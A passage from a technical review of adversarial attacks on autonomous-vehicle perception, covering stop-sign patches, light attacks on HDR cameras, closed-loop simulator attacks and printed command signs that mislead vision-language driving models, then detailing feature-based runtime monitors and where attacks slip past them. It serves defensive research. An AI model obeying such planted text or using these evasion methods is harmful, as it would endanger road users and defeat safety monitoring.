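to stop. With hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10, 15 and 20 metres at the three speeds. A car that has already found the sign and started to brake will stop even if the sign then vanishes. The attack of Zhao and colleagues on YOLOv3 failed for this reason. Between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

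Wang and colleagues (2023) then designed patches to work from where the sign first becomes detectable to where the car must brake. They also trained more often on small signs, because the number of frames in which an approaching sign appears at a given pixel size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. With these changes, the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose by around 70 percentage points. Against YOLOv5, their patch succeeded in 80% of runs at 30 mph and all runs at 35 mph, but only 10% at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the patch has to keep working closer to the sign, which is harder.

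The earlier attacks can still cause violations and collisions in simulation. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, an unimproved patch that Jia and colleagues published in 2022 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the improved version in 82%. The simulation may also understate the effect of these attacks, because it chose independently, within each distance range, whether the detector missed the object in each frame. It therefore probably produced fewer long runs of missed detections than a real camera would.

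### Transfer to a network the attacker doesn't know

Two recent papers report that patches made on one network transfer well to others, and both results need some unpacking.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that mAP overstates how well hiding attacks work. A patch can break one correct box around a pedestrian into several small ones, or shrink it to the upper body. Either change lowers mAP because no remaining box reaches the required IoU, but those boxes still give the vehicle a reason to stop. In their examples, mAP fell nearly to zero although the detector found some part of every person. They therefore count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no predicted box touching them.

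This measure is strict about boxes, but one missed person in a crowd is enough for an image to count as a successful attack. It can therefore give a higher figure than the old success rate, which is the share of people without a correct box. A patch made on Faster R-CNN with an earlier method, T-SEA, scored 47.2% on YOLOv5 by the new measure and 41.1% by the old one. Partial boxes can also be harmful, since a box around only someone's head and shoulders could mislead software that uses the bottom of the box to estimate distance.

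Cao and colleagues also found that patches trained on pictures about 600 pixels wide worked less well on driving images, which are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide and show people much smaller. They used a new loss and padded some training images to imitate these conditions. For a patch made using YOLOv2, this raised the average success rate over seven driving data sets from 35.9%, with T-SEA, to 47.7%. But the software pasted the patch onto every person in the image, so a real attacker would have to get everyone in view to wear it.

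*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that many patch studies lack. It compares an adversarial patch, made using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, with plain white, grey and noisy patches. On COCO, the mAP of SSD, which was not used to make the adversarial patch, was 52.1% with the white patch and 32.1% with the adversarial one. That 20-point difference is the effect of the pattern rather than of covering part of the object. The same difference was 30 points on YOLOv5 and 16 on Faster R-CNN.

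SSD was the only unfamiliar detector in that comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence for transfer in general. Zhu and colleagues also put the patch on trucks in the CARLA simulator and printed it for indoor and outdoor scenes. They present those results as pictures without success rates. The pictures show that the patch can still work after printing, but not how often.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

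The most direct test of transfer is to show the pattern to a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The few such tests that followed used a single model of car, until *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent models from popular brands.

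Wang and colleagues (2024) tested three hiding attacks, each made on two public detectors, against five combinations of car and sign. They drove each of the 30 resulting combinations three times on top of a parking structure in bright sun. Two of the 30 succeeded (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks the attacks weren't made for. Poor reproduction can't explain the difference, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks they were made for.

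Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car in all three runs. One was the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack by Jia and colleagues, with a reported rate of 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. Success on academic detectors therefore poorly predicted which commercial system would fail. Three runs per combination can also miss a moderately good attack, since one that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three.

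The way these systems remember signs may partly explain this. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Unlike a tracker that drops an object after a few missed frames, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its position. With such a memory, one successful creation attack is enough to store a false sign, but a hiding attack has to work every time the car could register the real one.

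Let x be the chance of success in one period long enough for a sign to register, and m the number of such periods during the approach. If the periods are independent, the chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{hide} = x^m, \qquad P_{create} = 1-(1-x)^m .$$

With x at 50% and m at 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a creation attack 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this correction to success rates measured at six distances. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1% on the detector it was made for, and the other two hiding attacks fell below 7%. On detectors it was not made for, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack had a corrected rate of 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for their creation attack.

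If successes cluster, the correction overstates how hard hiding is, for the reason given earlier. Memory can't explain all the results either, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the one that failed had it. The test speed may also have helped the cars, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, against about 3 seconds at 35 mph, and so has far more chances to register the sign. The tests on real cars included no creation attacks, although the formula suggests that these deserve more attention.

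### Attacks on the camera

Printed patterns have to survive the camera's optics and processing, but other attacks target the camera itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes several that use light. In one, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the network read it as 80. In another, flickering LEDs put stripes invisible to people across the camera's image of a sign, because many cameras read an image row by row. A third used reflective patches that show up only in a car's headlights.

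*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) shows how to attack high dynamic range (HDR) cameras with light. Many of these cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both the sky and the shadows. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays the same throughout. A pulsed light adds different amounts of light to different exposures, which can make the merged image darker even though the attacker has added light.

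The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera but does not need access to it, knowledge of its software or exact synchronisation. Results varied widely across the eight camera platforms tested. Extreme darkening affected 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze battery-powered camera. The Wyze camera entered its low-visibility response in all ten trials with the attack, and in none with steady light or random flashing.

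The evidence for driving is more limited. Domeke and colleagues pointed a stationary comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, at outdoor scenes. In the traffic-cone scene, 23.0% of frames showed severe darkening around the cone. The display also stopped showing the planned path or the blocked-path warning that appeared in the control trials, though the researchers don't attribute this to any particular part of OpenPilot. A tracker could keep following the cone if the dark frames are scattered, but a cluster of them might hide it long enough to affect the car's driving. In simulation, the attack was strongest at night, at short range and with the light aimed almost straight at the camera. It doesn't target cameras that capture bright and dark areas in a single shot.

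The defence tested in the study compares the exposures and rejects the odd one out before they are merged and passed to the detector. In a night-time test with three exposures, it identified the corrupted one in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures, but the test ran in the study's own reconstruction software, not in a commercial camera.

### What happens when the whole car responds

Recorded images can't show how one mistake leads to the next. If a blurred frame makes a car drift out of its lane, the next frame shows a different scene, which the planner also has to handle. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested attacks in a closed loop, where the car's actions determine what its cameras record next. The tests used the CARLA simulator and two research agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions.

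They simulated three attacks without access to either agent's network. One imitated the blur that sound waves cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, one added faint changes that make detectors report ghost objects, and one imitated electromagnetic interference in the camera's wiring. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. The table gives the scores for the strongest setting of each attack.

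| Agent and attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The reported falls of up to 99% come from the worst results. Blurring every 11th frame, about twice a second, was enough to cut Transfuser's score to 36, the same score that two collisions with other vehicles would produce. A monitor that raised an alarm only after ten abnormal frames in a row would miss that attack.

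The other scores are much less regular. Interference on every fourth frame had no effect on Transfuser's score, but interference on every 11th cut it to 21.6. Interfuser sometimes did better under attack, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it timed out. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a distortion falls on something important at a critical moment. All the scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres, so small differences mean little. The study is good evidence that severe blur can severely impair these two agents' driving, but its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for commercial vehicles, because their software and sensors differ.

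The agents failed even though the attacks left the vehicles' other sensors alone. A second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight when the camera is wrong, and it gives attackers another target. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that adds false points to lidar data to match the camera data, which defeats a simple check for disagreement between the two. Wang, Luo and colleagues expect cross-checks with lidar to make attacks harder but not impossible.

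### Signs that give orders

Some newer vehicles and robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked such systems with readable printed commands, using a search to choose each sign's wording, colour, font, size and position. In one example, a sign saying "Proceed" failed, but the same word in different colours made the driving system DriveLM go on when it should have stopped. The attack misled DriveLM in up to 81.8% of cases in simulation and succeeded at least 87% of the time in tests with a real robotic vehicle. A monitor that looks for unusual features may miss these signs, because a legible sign can look ordinary to the detector and the danger comes from how another model acts on its meaning.

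### What to change in the tests

Researchers ran all of these experiments in simulators, laboratories and outdoor tests, so the results indicate what an attacker could achieve but don't measure how often anyone tries it on a public road. They still give good reasons to change how monitors are tested.

Tests should use sequences of frames instead of single frames, and should record the car's distance from the sign when each alarm comes. Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph, its camera can first pick up a stop sign from 45 metres away, and it must start braking by 20 metres. It covers those 25 metres in 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames at 20 frames a second. An alarm in the 33rd frame would count as a detection in a frame-by-frame test but would come too late for the car to stop at the line. Each sequence also needs a matching drive past an unaltered sign.

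The monitor may have even less time to respond to creation attacks. If a car stores a false sign in memory after one second, the monitor has at most 20 frames to prevent this. A later alarm could still warn the driver, but the false sign would stay in memory unless the software could also delete it.

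## Building a monitor on the detector's features

The designer of a monitor has to choose which features to read, determine their normal values, and score any departure from them. Each choice makes some of the attacks described above harder to catch. Most of the designs below leave the detector unchanged and copy feature values from its layers as it runs.

### Which layer to read

Monitors have traditionally used a network's late layers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, monitored layers close to the output because neurons there generally represent high-level features, such as wheels rather than edges. Hashemi and colleagues monitored the last two hidden layers of Poly-YOLO because earlier work on classifiers had found that late layers made more accurate monitors. Another reason to monitor late layers for attacks is that no attack can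 change the predicted boxes without changing the last hidden layer's activations.

But a successful hiding attack may leave the last layer with the values it normally has for bare pavement, while an earlier layer could still hold the edges and colours of the patch. A monitor that reads only the last layer may therefore get the least evidence of an attack when the attack is most successful.

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, compared layers more systematically by training the same small monitor on one layer at a time of ResNet-50, a common backbone, inside a Faster R-CNN detector. Their theory favoured four layers, each in a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. Every ResNet-50 block has such a shortcut, which helps preserve differences between images as they pass through the network, but only these four shortcuts contain a convolution followed by batch normalisation,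 which rescales each feature using a mean and variance from the training data. Those two numbers are wrong for an unfamiliar image, so the rescaled values can be abnormally large. The four layers were among the best of some 60, and together they beat random sets of up to 16 others.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't establish a general method for choosing layers. The test inputs were unfamiliar objects, not attacks, and a few layers that the theory doesn't select did about as well. The rule selects no layer in YOLOv3, because its shortcuts contain no convolution. A builder with a different detector should repeat the comparison on validation data and choose the layers before running the final tests. In *DAAIN*, Von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021) mostly avoided having to choose layers by sampling activations, the output values of neurons, from across the network.

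### One score per frame or one per box

An image-level monitor gives the whole frame one score, and a box-level monitor scores each object that the detector reports. The difference matters most for small patches. The patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the example frame covers half a percent of the image. If 5% of neurons take unusual values in an ordinary image, and the patch makes every neuron in its own area unusual, the share for the whole frame rises from 5% to about 5.5%. Two ordinary streets could easily differ by that much. If the patch is on a van whose box measures 300 by 200 pixels, the share inside that box rises from 5% to 21%.

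The real contrast is probably smaller, because a neuron in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a patch also affects neurons beyond its edges. But the example shows why a patch can be obvious in one box and invisible in the average.

Box-level monitors have a worse problem with hiding attacks, because a hidden pedestrian has no box to score. They also can't score a kangaroo that the detector ignores, although they can score one that it reports as a pedestrian. They are better suited to creation and alteration attacks, which leave a box to score.

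Scoring each box separately also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a frame contains 30 objects, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 79% of ordinary frames will trigger at least one. To keep the rate per frame at 5%, the builder has to cut the rate per box to about 0.17%. The advantage of scoring each box is that an alarm identifies a particular object, so the planner can respond cautiously to that object and still use the other detections in the frame.

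Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use this multiplication of errors to argue for image-level monitoring over methods that score every pixel, where a single mistake anywhere gives a false alarm. They add that an image with one anomaly probably contains other undetected ones, so the vehicle should reprocess all of it. That is reasonable for fog or an unfamiliar country, but much less convincing for a sticker on one sign, since the rest of the street may be ordinary.

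A builder could also score each cell of the detector's grid and keep the highest score. This would cover places where the detector reports nothing, without diluting a patch's effect by averaging over the whole image. But even the coarsest grid in the example frame has 1,920 cells, and each could raise a false alarm. Running an image-level and a box-level monitor side by side is easier to calibrate, and it has at least some chance of detecting both hidden and invented objects.

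### Counting neurons outside their usual range

Hashemi and colleagues made a very simple image-level monitor for Poly-YOLO. It began as a monitor for classifiers, with separate normal neuron values for each class. If the network labelled an image "truck", the monitor compared the network's neuron values with those that trucks usually produced.

Street images don't fit that scheme, because an image with a car and a pedestrian belongs to both classes. The pedestrian also affects only a small share of the neurons, in a different place each time, so most of the "pedestrian" values would describe roads and buildings. Hashemi and colleagues therefore dropped the classes and used one set of normal values for everything, reasoning that street scenes are much alike apart from the objects in them. The monitor then needs only one check per image, instead of one for every class the image contains.

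They ran the finished detector on 500 images from Cityscapes, the set of street scenes on which it had been trained. For each neuron i in the monitored layer they recorded the activation h_i(x) on every image x, then calculated its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The score of a new image is the share of neurons that fall outside that range:

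$$A(x) = \frac{\big|\{\,i \in M : |h_i(x)-\mu_i| > k\,\sigma_i\,\}\big|}{|M|},$$

where M is the set of monitored neurons and k is close to 2. If the builder monitors 1,000 neurons and 80 are outside, the score is 0.08.

In a convolutional layer, each position in the grid has its own neurons, so the monitor has different normal values for the top of the frame, usually sky or buildings, and the bottom, usually road. This makes it sensitive to anything that shifts the whole scene, such as mounting the camera at a different height, whether or not the detector still works well.

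Counting ignores how far each neuron deviates. A neuron at 2.1 standard deviations adds as much to the score as one at 20, so an attack that pushes ten neurons to extreme values and leaves the other 990 unchanged raises the score by at most 0.01. The score therefore rises more for changes that affect many neurons slightly, such as noise across the frame, than for changes that affect a few neurons strongly.

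The bell curve also fits one of the two layers poorly. Poly-YOLO's last hidden layer is a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Suppose a neuron's input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the leaky ReLU, its mean is about 0.39 and its standard deviation 0.59, so with k = 2 the normal range runs from −0.78 to 1.57. An input of −5 becomes −0.05, which is well inside that range. A neuron like this can leave its range by responding too strongly, but not by responding too weakly.

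When an attack hides a pedestrian, the activations of some neurons might drop. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values, so the drop may be easier to detect in the output of the batch normalisation layer just before it, where a value of −5 is still −5. Hashemi and colleagues monitored each layer separately and detected slightly more FGSM-attacked images at the leaky ReLU layer. They did not design their attack specifically to hide objects, so a builder worried about hiding has reason to monitor both layers.

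### Turning the count into a p-value

A score of 0.08, meaning that 80 of the 1,000 neurons are outside their ranges, doesn't by itself show that an image is unusual. A dark street or a lorry close to the camera moves hundreds of neurons at once, so such a score may be fairly common. If the neurons varied independently and each had a 5% chance of falling outside its range, an ordinary image would have about 50 outside, and fewer than one in ten thousand would have 80 or more. The alarm level therefore can't be set with a formula that assumes independence.

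Hashemi and colleagues used a conformal method instead, which compares the new score with scores from real images. They set aside 100 ordinary Cityscapes images, called the calibration set C, that had played no part in calculating the means and deviations. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

$$p(x) = \frac{\big|\{\,c \in C : A(c) \ge A(x)\,\}\big|}{|C|}.$$

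If 3 of the 100 calibration images score 0.08 or more, p is 0.03, and a monitor with a 5% threshold raises an alarm. A lower p-value means a more abnormal image, so 1 − p can serve as the monitor score.

The p-value measures how often ordinary images look at least this strange. It isn't the probability that the image is ordinary, which also depends on how common attacks are. The p-value can be used to control false alarms. If a new ordinary image comes from the same source as the 100 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101, provided there are no ties. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution and however the neurons depend on one another.

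The exact false alarm rate depends on how p is calculated. Conformal methods often add one to both the count and the size of the calibration set, which would make p equal to 4/101, or 0.040, in the example. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05, the false alarm rate is 5/101, just under 5%, with this adjustment and 6/101, or 5.9%, without it. The difference is small with 100 calibration images but larger with 20.

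Small calibration sets also make p-values coarse. With 100 images, p can take only 101 values, and any image stranger than all of them gets 0. Hashemi and colleagues first tried 100 pictures from another German street data set, and all of them got 0. A vehicle should therefore also log the raw score, since p = 0 can mean either a slightly odd frame or a completely black one. Box-level monitors need far more calibration data. A false alarm rate of 0.17% per box requires at least about 600 ordinary boxes.

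Driving video is difficult for the method because successive frames are nearly identical. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate across many separate streets may give false alarms continuously for ten seconds in one tunnel, then none for minutes. The choice of calibration images also matters. Hashemi and colleagues noticed that some of their randomly chosen images affected the p-values much more than others.

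A builder can replace A with any of the scores below and calibrate in the same way, because the procedure does not depend on counting neurons.

### Measuring distance in feature space

Checking neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that puts both at 1.5 is ordinary, but one that puts the first at 1.5 and the second at −1.5 is very unusual. The interval monitor counts neither neuron in the second image, because both are within two standard deviations of their means.

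The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. If z is the vector of features, μ its mean over the training data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

Because of the inverse matrix, a step adds little to the distance in directions where ordinary features vary a lot, and much more in directions where they hardly vary. In the example, the distance is 1.5 when both neurons are at 1.5, and 6.7 when their values are the same size but have opposite signs.

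According to von Baußnern and colleagues, Lee and others proposed this distance in 2018 as a single way to detect both OOD inputs and attacks on classifiers. They fitted a bell curve to each class's features, taken from early as well as late layers. The monitor score is the distance to the nearest class mean, so a feature vector counts as normal if it is close to that of a typical car or pedestrian, but not if it lies halfway between them. This score suits box-level features because each box contains roughly one object.

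Whole frames are harder to monitor because they have so many features. YOLOv3's finest grid has 30,720 cells for the example frame, and with 256 features per cell, the covariance matrix would have about 60 trillion entries. Even 1,000 features are too many for 500 training images, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. A builder can average each feature over the frame first, but then a small patch barely changes the result. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix makes it invertible, but the distance then depends on an arbitrary number.

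Nearest-neighbour monitors don't assume any shape. They store the feature vectors of the training data and measure how far away the K-th closest one is:

$$s_K(z) = \lVert z - z_{(K)} \rVert,$$

where z_(K) is the K-th nearest stored vector. With K = 1, a single mislabelled or freakish training example makes everything near it look normal. A larger K requires a whole neighbourhood of examples. In the version that Wilson and colleagues used for comparison, K = 100 on the layer before the output gave the best results. But if the training data contain only 60 people on horseback, the hundredth neighbour of a rider is always something else, and riders look abnormal however familiar they are to the detector.

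This method requires memory for the stored examples and time to search them. Half a million boxes with 1,024 features each take up about 2 gigabytes, and an exact search compares every new box with all of them. Storing fewer examples or using an approximate search makes the method practical, though it may cause false alarms on rare but ordinary objects.

Both distances give a low score to an attack that makes a pedestrian's features resemble those of pavement.

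### Recording which neurons are on

Cheng and colleagues instead keep less information about each neuron. A ReLU layer outputs zero for negative inputs, so each neuron can be treated as either on or off. Cheng and colleagues write the layer's state as a string of ones and zeros, and store the strings produced by correctly classified training images of each class. When the network labels a new image "stop sign", the monitor checks whether the image's string is among those stored for stop signs.

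Requiring an exact match would cause far too many alarms, so the monitor also accepts strings that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each stored string covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns out of about a trillion. Cheng and colleagues increased γ until most validation images raised no alarm and an alarm was reasonably likely to mean a wrong label.

Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed chain of yes-or-no questions. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. But these diagrams become unmanageable beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they kept only the neurons with the most influence on the class score, measured by the score's gradient. They also did this in their stop-sign monitor, keeping 21 of 84 neurons.

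An alarm from this monitor proves, without any statistical assumption, that the network is in a state unlike any the monitor stored from training, which is an unusual advantage for anyone who has to certify the method. It doesn't prove that the network made an error. In the traffic-sign test with the widest margin, the network had labelled nearly half of the flagged images correctly. The absence of an alarm proves even less. A neuron counts as "on" whether its activation is 0.1 or 50, so an attack can change activations enormously without changing the pattern of which neurons are on.

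Cheng and colleagues tested classifiers, including one that picks out the car ahead from boxes and lane markings, and they suggest that the technique should apply directly to YOLO. The monitor would then check one pattern per grid cell, including cells where an attack has removed the box. This is plausible, but they don't account for the 200-neuron limit, the thousands of cells, or the fact that most cells contain only background.

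### Normalising flows on sampled activations

A normalising flow is a neural network that learns the shape of a distribution instead of assuming one. It transforms complicated data x into simple data z that should follow a standard bell curve in every dimension, and every step is reversible. The probability density of x follows from that of z:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

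The last term corrects for the amount by which the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x. To keep it easy to calculate, each step of the flow leaves one part of the data unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the rest:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 \odot s(z_1) + t(z_1).$$

The functions s and t can be as complicated as the builder likes, because reversing the step never requires reversing them. For example, suppose x = (1, 3) holds two activations, s gives 0.5 and t gives −1. Then z₂ = 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The log density of z under the bell curve is −2.46 and the correction is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the log density of x is −3.15. Training adjusts s and t to make the log density of ordinary data as high as possible, and mixing the values between steps lets each value influence all the others.

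A whole network has too many activations for a flow to model, so Von Baußnern and colleagues sampled a subset. They enlarged every layer's grid to the size of the input image, stacked the layers into a block and picked random points in it, with a minimum distance between them. This pattern, called blue noise, covers the block evenly without being regular. One setting gave them 262 activations and another 1,784. They used the same points for every image.

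They justify sampling so few points by arguing that an attack confined to one region affects activations far outside it. An image-level monitor needs this to be true to detect patches, but their tests didn't check it, because every perturbation they used covered the full image. Only about nine of the 1,784 points would lie over the half-percent patch in the example frame, so the monitor would depend almost entirely on the patch's effect on activations elsewhere.

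Their flow did not give attacked and unfamiliar images lower densities than ordinary ones, so −log p(x), the obvious choice, is a poor monitor score. The same problem arose with the house numbers in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. One possible cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If z has 1,784 independent values with a variance of 1, their squares add up to about 1,784, with a standard deviation of about 60. An image for which they add up to 1,500 gets a higher density than practically any training image, although that sum is nearly five standard deviations below the mean.

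Von Baußnern and colleagues therefore kept z and scored it in other ways. The one that did best on average makes a histogram of each dimension from ordinary images and adds up the rarity of the new values:

$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{\mathrm{hist}_i(z_i)},$$

where hist_i gives the height of the histogram for dimension i. This corrects for dimensions that don't really follow a bell curve, but it goes back to checking values one at a time.

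The monitored network was ESPNet, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The monitor's construction doesn't depend on pixel labeling, but its settings may not carry over to a detector that draws boxes. The best versions took 56 to 103 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, so the faster ones could keep up with a camera running at ten frames a second. Von Baußnern and colleagues recommend keeping the sampling points secret so that an attacker can't calculate gradients through the monitor, but this works only as long as the points stay secret.

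### Inventing outliers during training

All the monitors described so far learn only from ordinary data. Another approach also trains the system on abnormal examples. Since nobody can collect every strange object in advance, it generates these examples in feature space.

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), published in 2022, fits a bell curve to the box features of each class, draws samples from the tails of each curve and trains the detector to treat them as outliers, according to *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023).

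Kumar and colleagues object that a sample far from one class may be close to another. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 for cars and 3 for vans, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A sample at 2.8 is very unlikely to be a car, so VOS could accept it as an outlier, but it is close to the average van. Training on it would teach the detector to treat ordinary vans as abnormal.

Flow Feature Synthesis fits one normalising flow to the features of all classes together. After enough training, the method runs the flow backwards to turn random numbers into artificial feature vectors, for example 200, and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. With too few samples, the least likely one is still ordinary, while with too many it is so extreme that the detector learns nothing about the boundary between ordinary features and outliers. A variant moves samples step by step towards lower density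 until they are on average as unlikely as the least likely real example.

Both methods then train the detector to separate real from artificial features by their energy. If h_j is the detector's raw score for class j, the energy is, in its simplest form,

$$E = -\log \sum_{j} e^{h_j}.$$

A box with raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for three classes has an energy of −6.0, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.9. High energy means no class fits well, so the monitor labels a box as an outlier if its energy exceeds a threshold.

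This makes sense for unfamiliar objects, but a creation or alteration attack raises the score of a false class, which lowers the energy. Raising the "stop sign" score from 6 to 9 lowers the energy to about −9.0, so the false sign looks more normal than a real one. Training on artificial outliers may move attacked features to higher energies, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

VOS and Flow Feature Synthesis also change the detector, since they train it and the energy score together. Hashemi and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of monitoring an already trained network. A vehicle maker would have to test the retrained detector's accuracy and safety again, and a supplier who delivers a finished detector may not permit retraining. The objection matters less for a new detector designed from scratch.

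### Training the monitor on attacked images

SAFE also uses artificial outliers but leaves the detector unchanged. Wilson and colleagues made a copy of each training image with a small FGSM perturbation. They ran the detector on both versions and extracted each object's features from the four chosen backbone layers, using the clean image's boxes for both. They then averaged each layer's features over the box and joined the results into one vector per object, which has 3,840 numbers for ResNet-50.

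A small three-layer network then learns to tell vectors of clean objects from vectors of perturbed ones. In operation, it gives each reported box a score between 0 and 1. The perturbation serves only as a stand-in for unfamiliar objects, since it is easy to make and requires no collection of real outliers. It must be large enough to make the two sets of vectors clearly different, but small enough to preserve the content of the image. For ResNet-50, ε between 4 and 8 on the usual 255-point scale worked well.

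SAFE's monitor was trained on attacked images, so it seems the obvious candidate for catching attacks, but Wilson and colleagues tested it only on unfamiliar objects. The monitor might learn the traces of one-step noise spread across a whole image, which a printed patch doesn't leave. Testing it with FGSM would also be close to testing it on its training data, so a fair test needs patches, perturbations made by other methods and the shuffled control described earlier.

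SAFE also can't score an object that an attack hides from the detector, even though it may have learned from many such objects in training. The training procedure takes its boxes from the clean image, so they include objects that the detector no longer finds after the perturbation. On the road, there is no clean copy to supply those boxes.

### Reading a separate network

Keser and colleagues use features from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use, instead of the detector's own features. They pass the detector's training images through the foundation model's image encoder, which turns each one into a vector of roughly 500 to 1,500 numbers, and describe the distribution of these vectors. The monitor then passes each new camera frame through the same encoder and scores how poorly its vector fits that distribution.

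The simplest description uses only directions. Keser and colleagues average the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, between the new frame and every training image. They consider this too slow for a vehicle and also offer a version that compares the frame with the mean training vector. In fact the average can be just as fast. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, giving u for the new frame and u_i for the training images, then

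$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot u_i \;=\; u \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\Big),$$

and the builder can calculate the bracket once in advance. The real weakness of both versions is that a single average direction describes sunny motorways and narrow streets badly if they form separate groups.

A Gaussian mixture model allows for several groups by adding up several bell curves:

$$p(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

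where π_j is the weight of group j. With 1,024 features, each group has more than half a million parameters, so the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes can't support many groups. Keser and colleagues chose the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They also tried normalising flows, which suited some encoders better, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data.

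A monitor that does not use the detector's features has the advantage of needing no access to the detector's weights or layers, so a vehicle maker could build one for a supplier's sealed system if it had a suitable set of the system's training images. The monitor also keeps working after the detector is updated, whereas every monitor built on the detector's own features needs new means, distances or patterns when the weights change.

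Because the encoder is independent of the detector, a perturbation made for the detector may hardly affect it, so an attacker doesn't automatically corrupt the monitor too. But if the perturbation is faint, the encoder's vector may barely change, and the monitor would then miss the attack. A large patch might register as a strange object, although its effect would be diluted, as it is in every image-level score. The benchmark's data sets contain fog, rain, night and unfamiliar objects but no attacks, so they can't show how well the monitor detects them.

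The second network also needs more computation than any other part of the designs described here. On a data-centre graphics card, the encoders processed between 16 and 64 full-size images a second, and in a vehicle they would have to share the computer with the detector. Keser and colleagues propose shrinking the images or checking only every n-th frame. Either change could make the monitor miss attacks. A smaller image loses the detail of a distant sticker, and in the attack that blurred every 11th frame, a monitor that checks every other frame would receive only half of the blurred ones.

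### The designs compared

The interval monitor is a sensible baseline for a finished detector whose layers can be inspected, because it takes an afternoon to build and every part is easy to check. A more elaborate monitor should have to outperform it on the same images. The table lists what each design requires; "layers" means access to the detector's internal values while it runs.

| Monitor | Access needed | Scores | Retrains the detector? | Main cost |
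|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian intervals (Hashemi and colleagues) | layers | image | no | two stored numbers and one comparison per neuron |
| Mahalanobis distance | layers | image or box | no | a matrix that grows with the square of the number of features |
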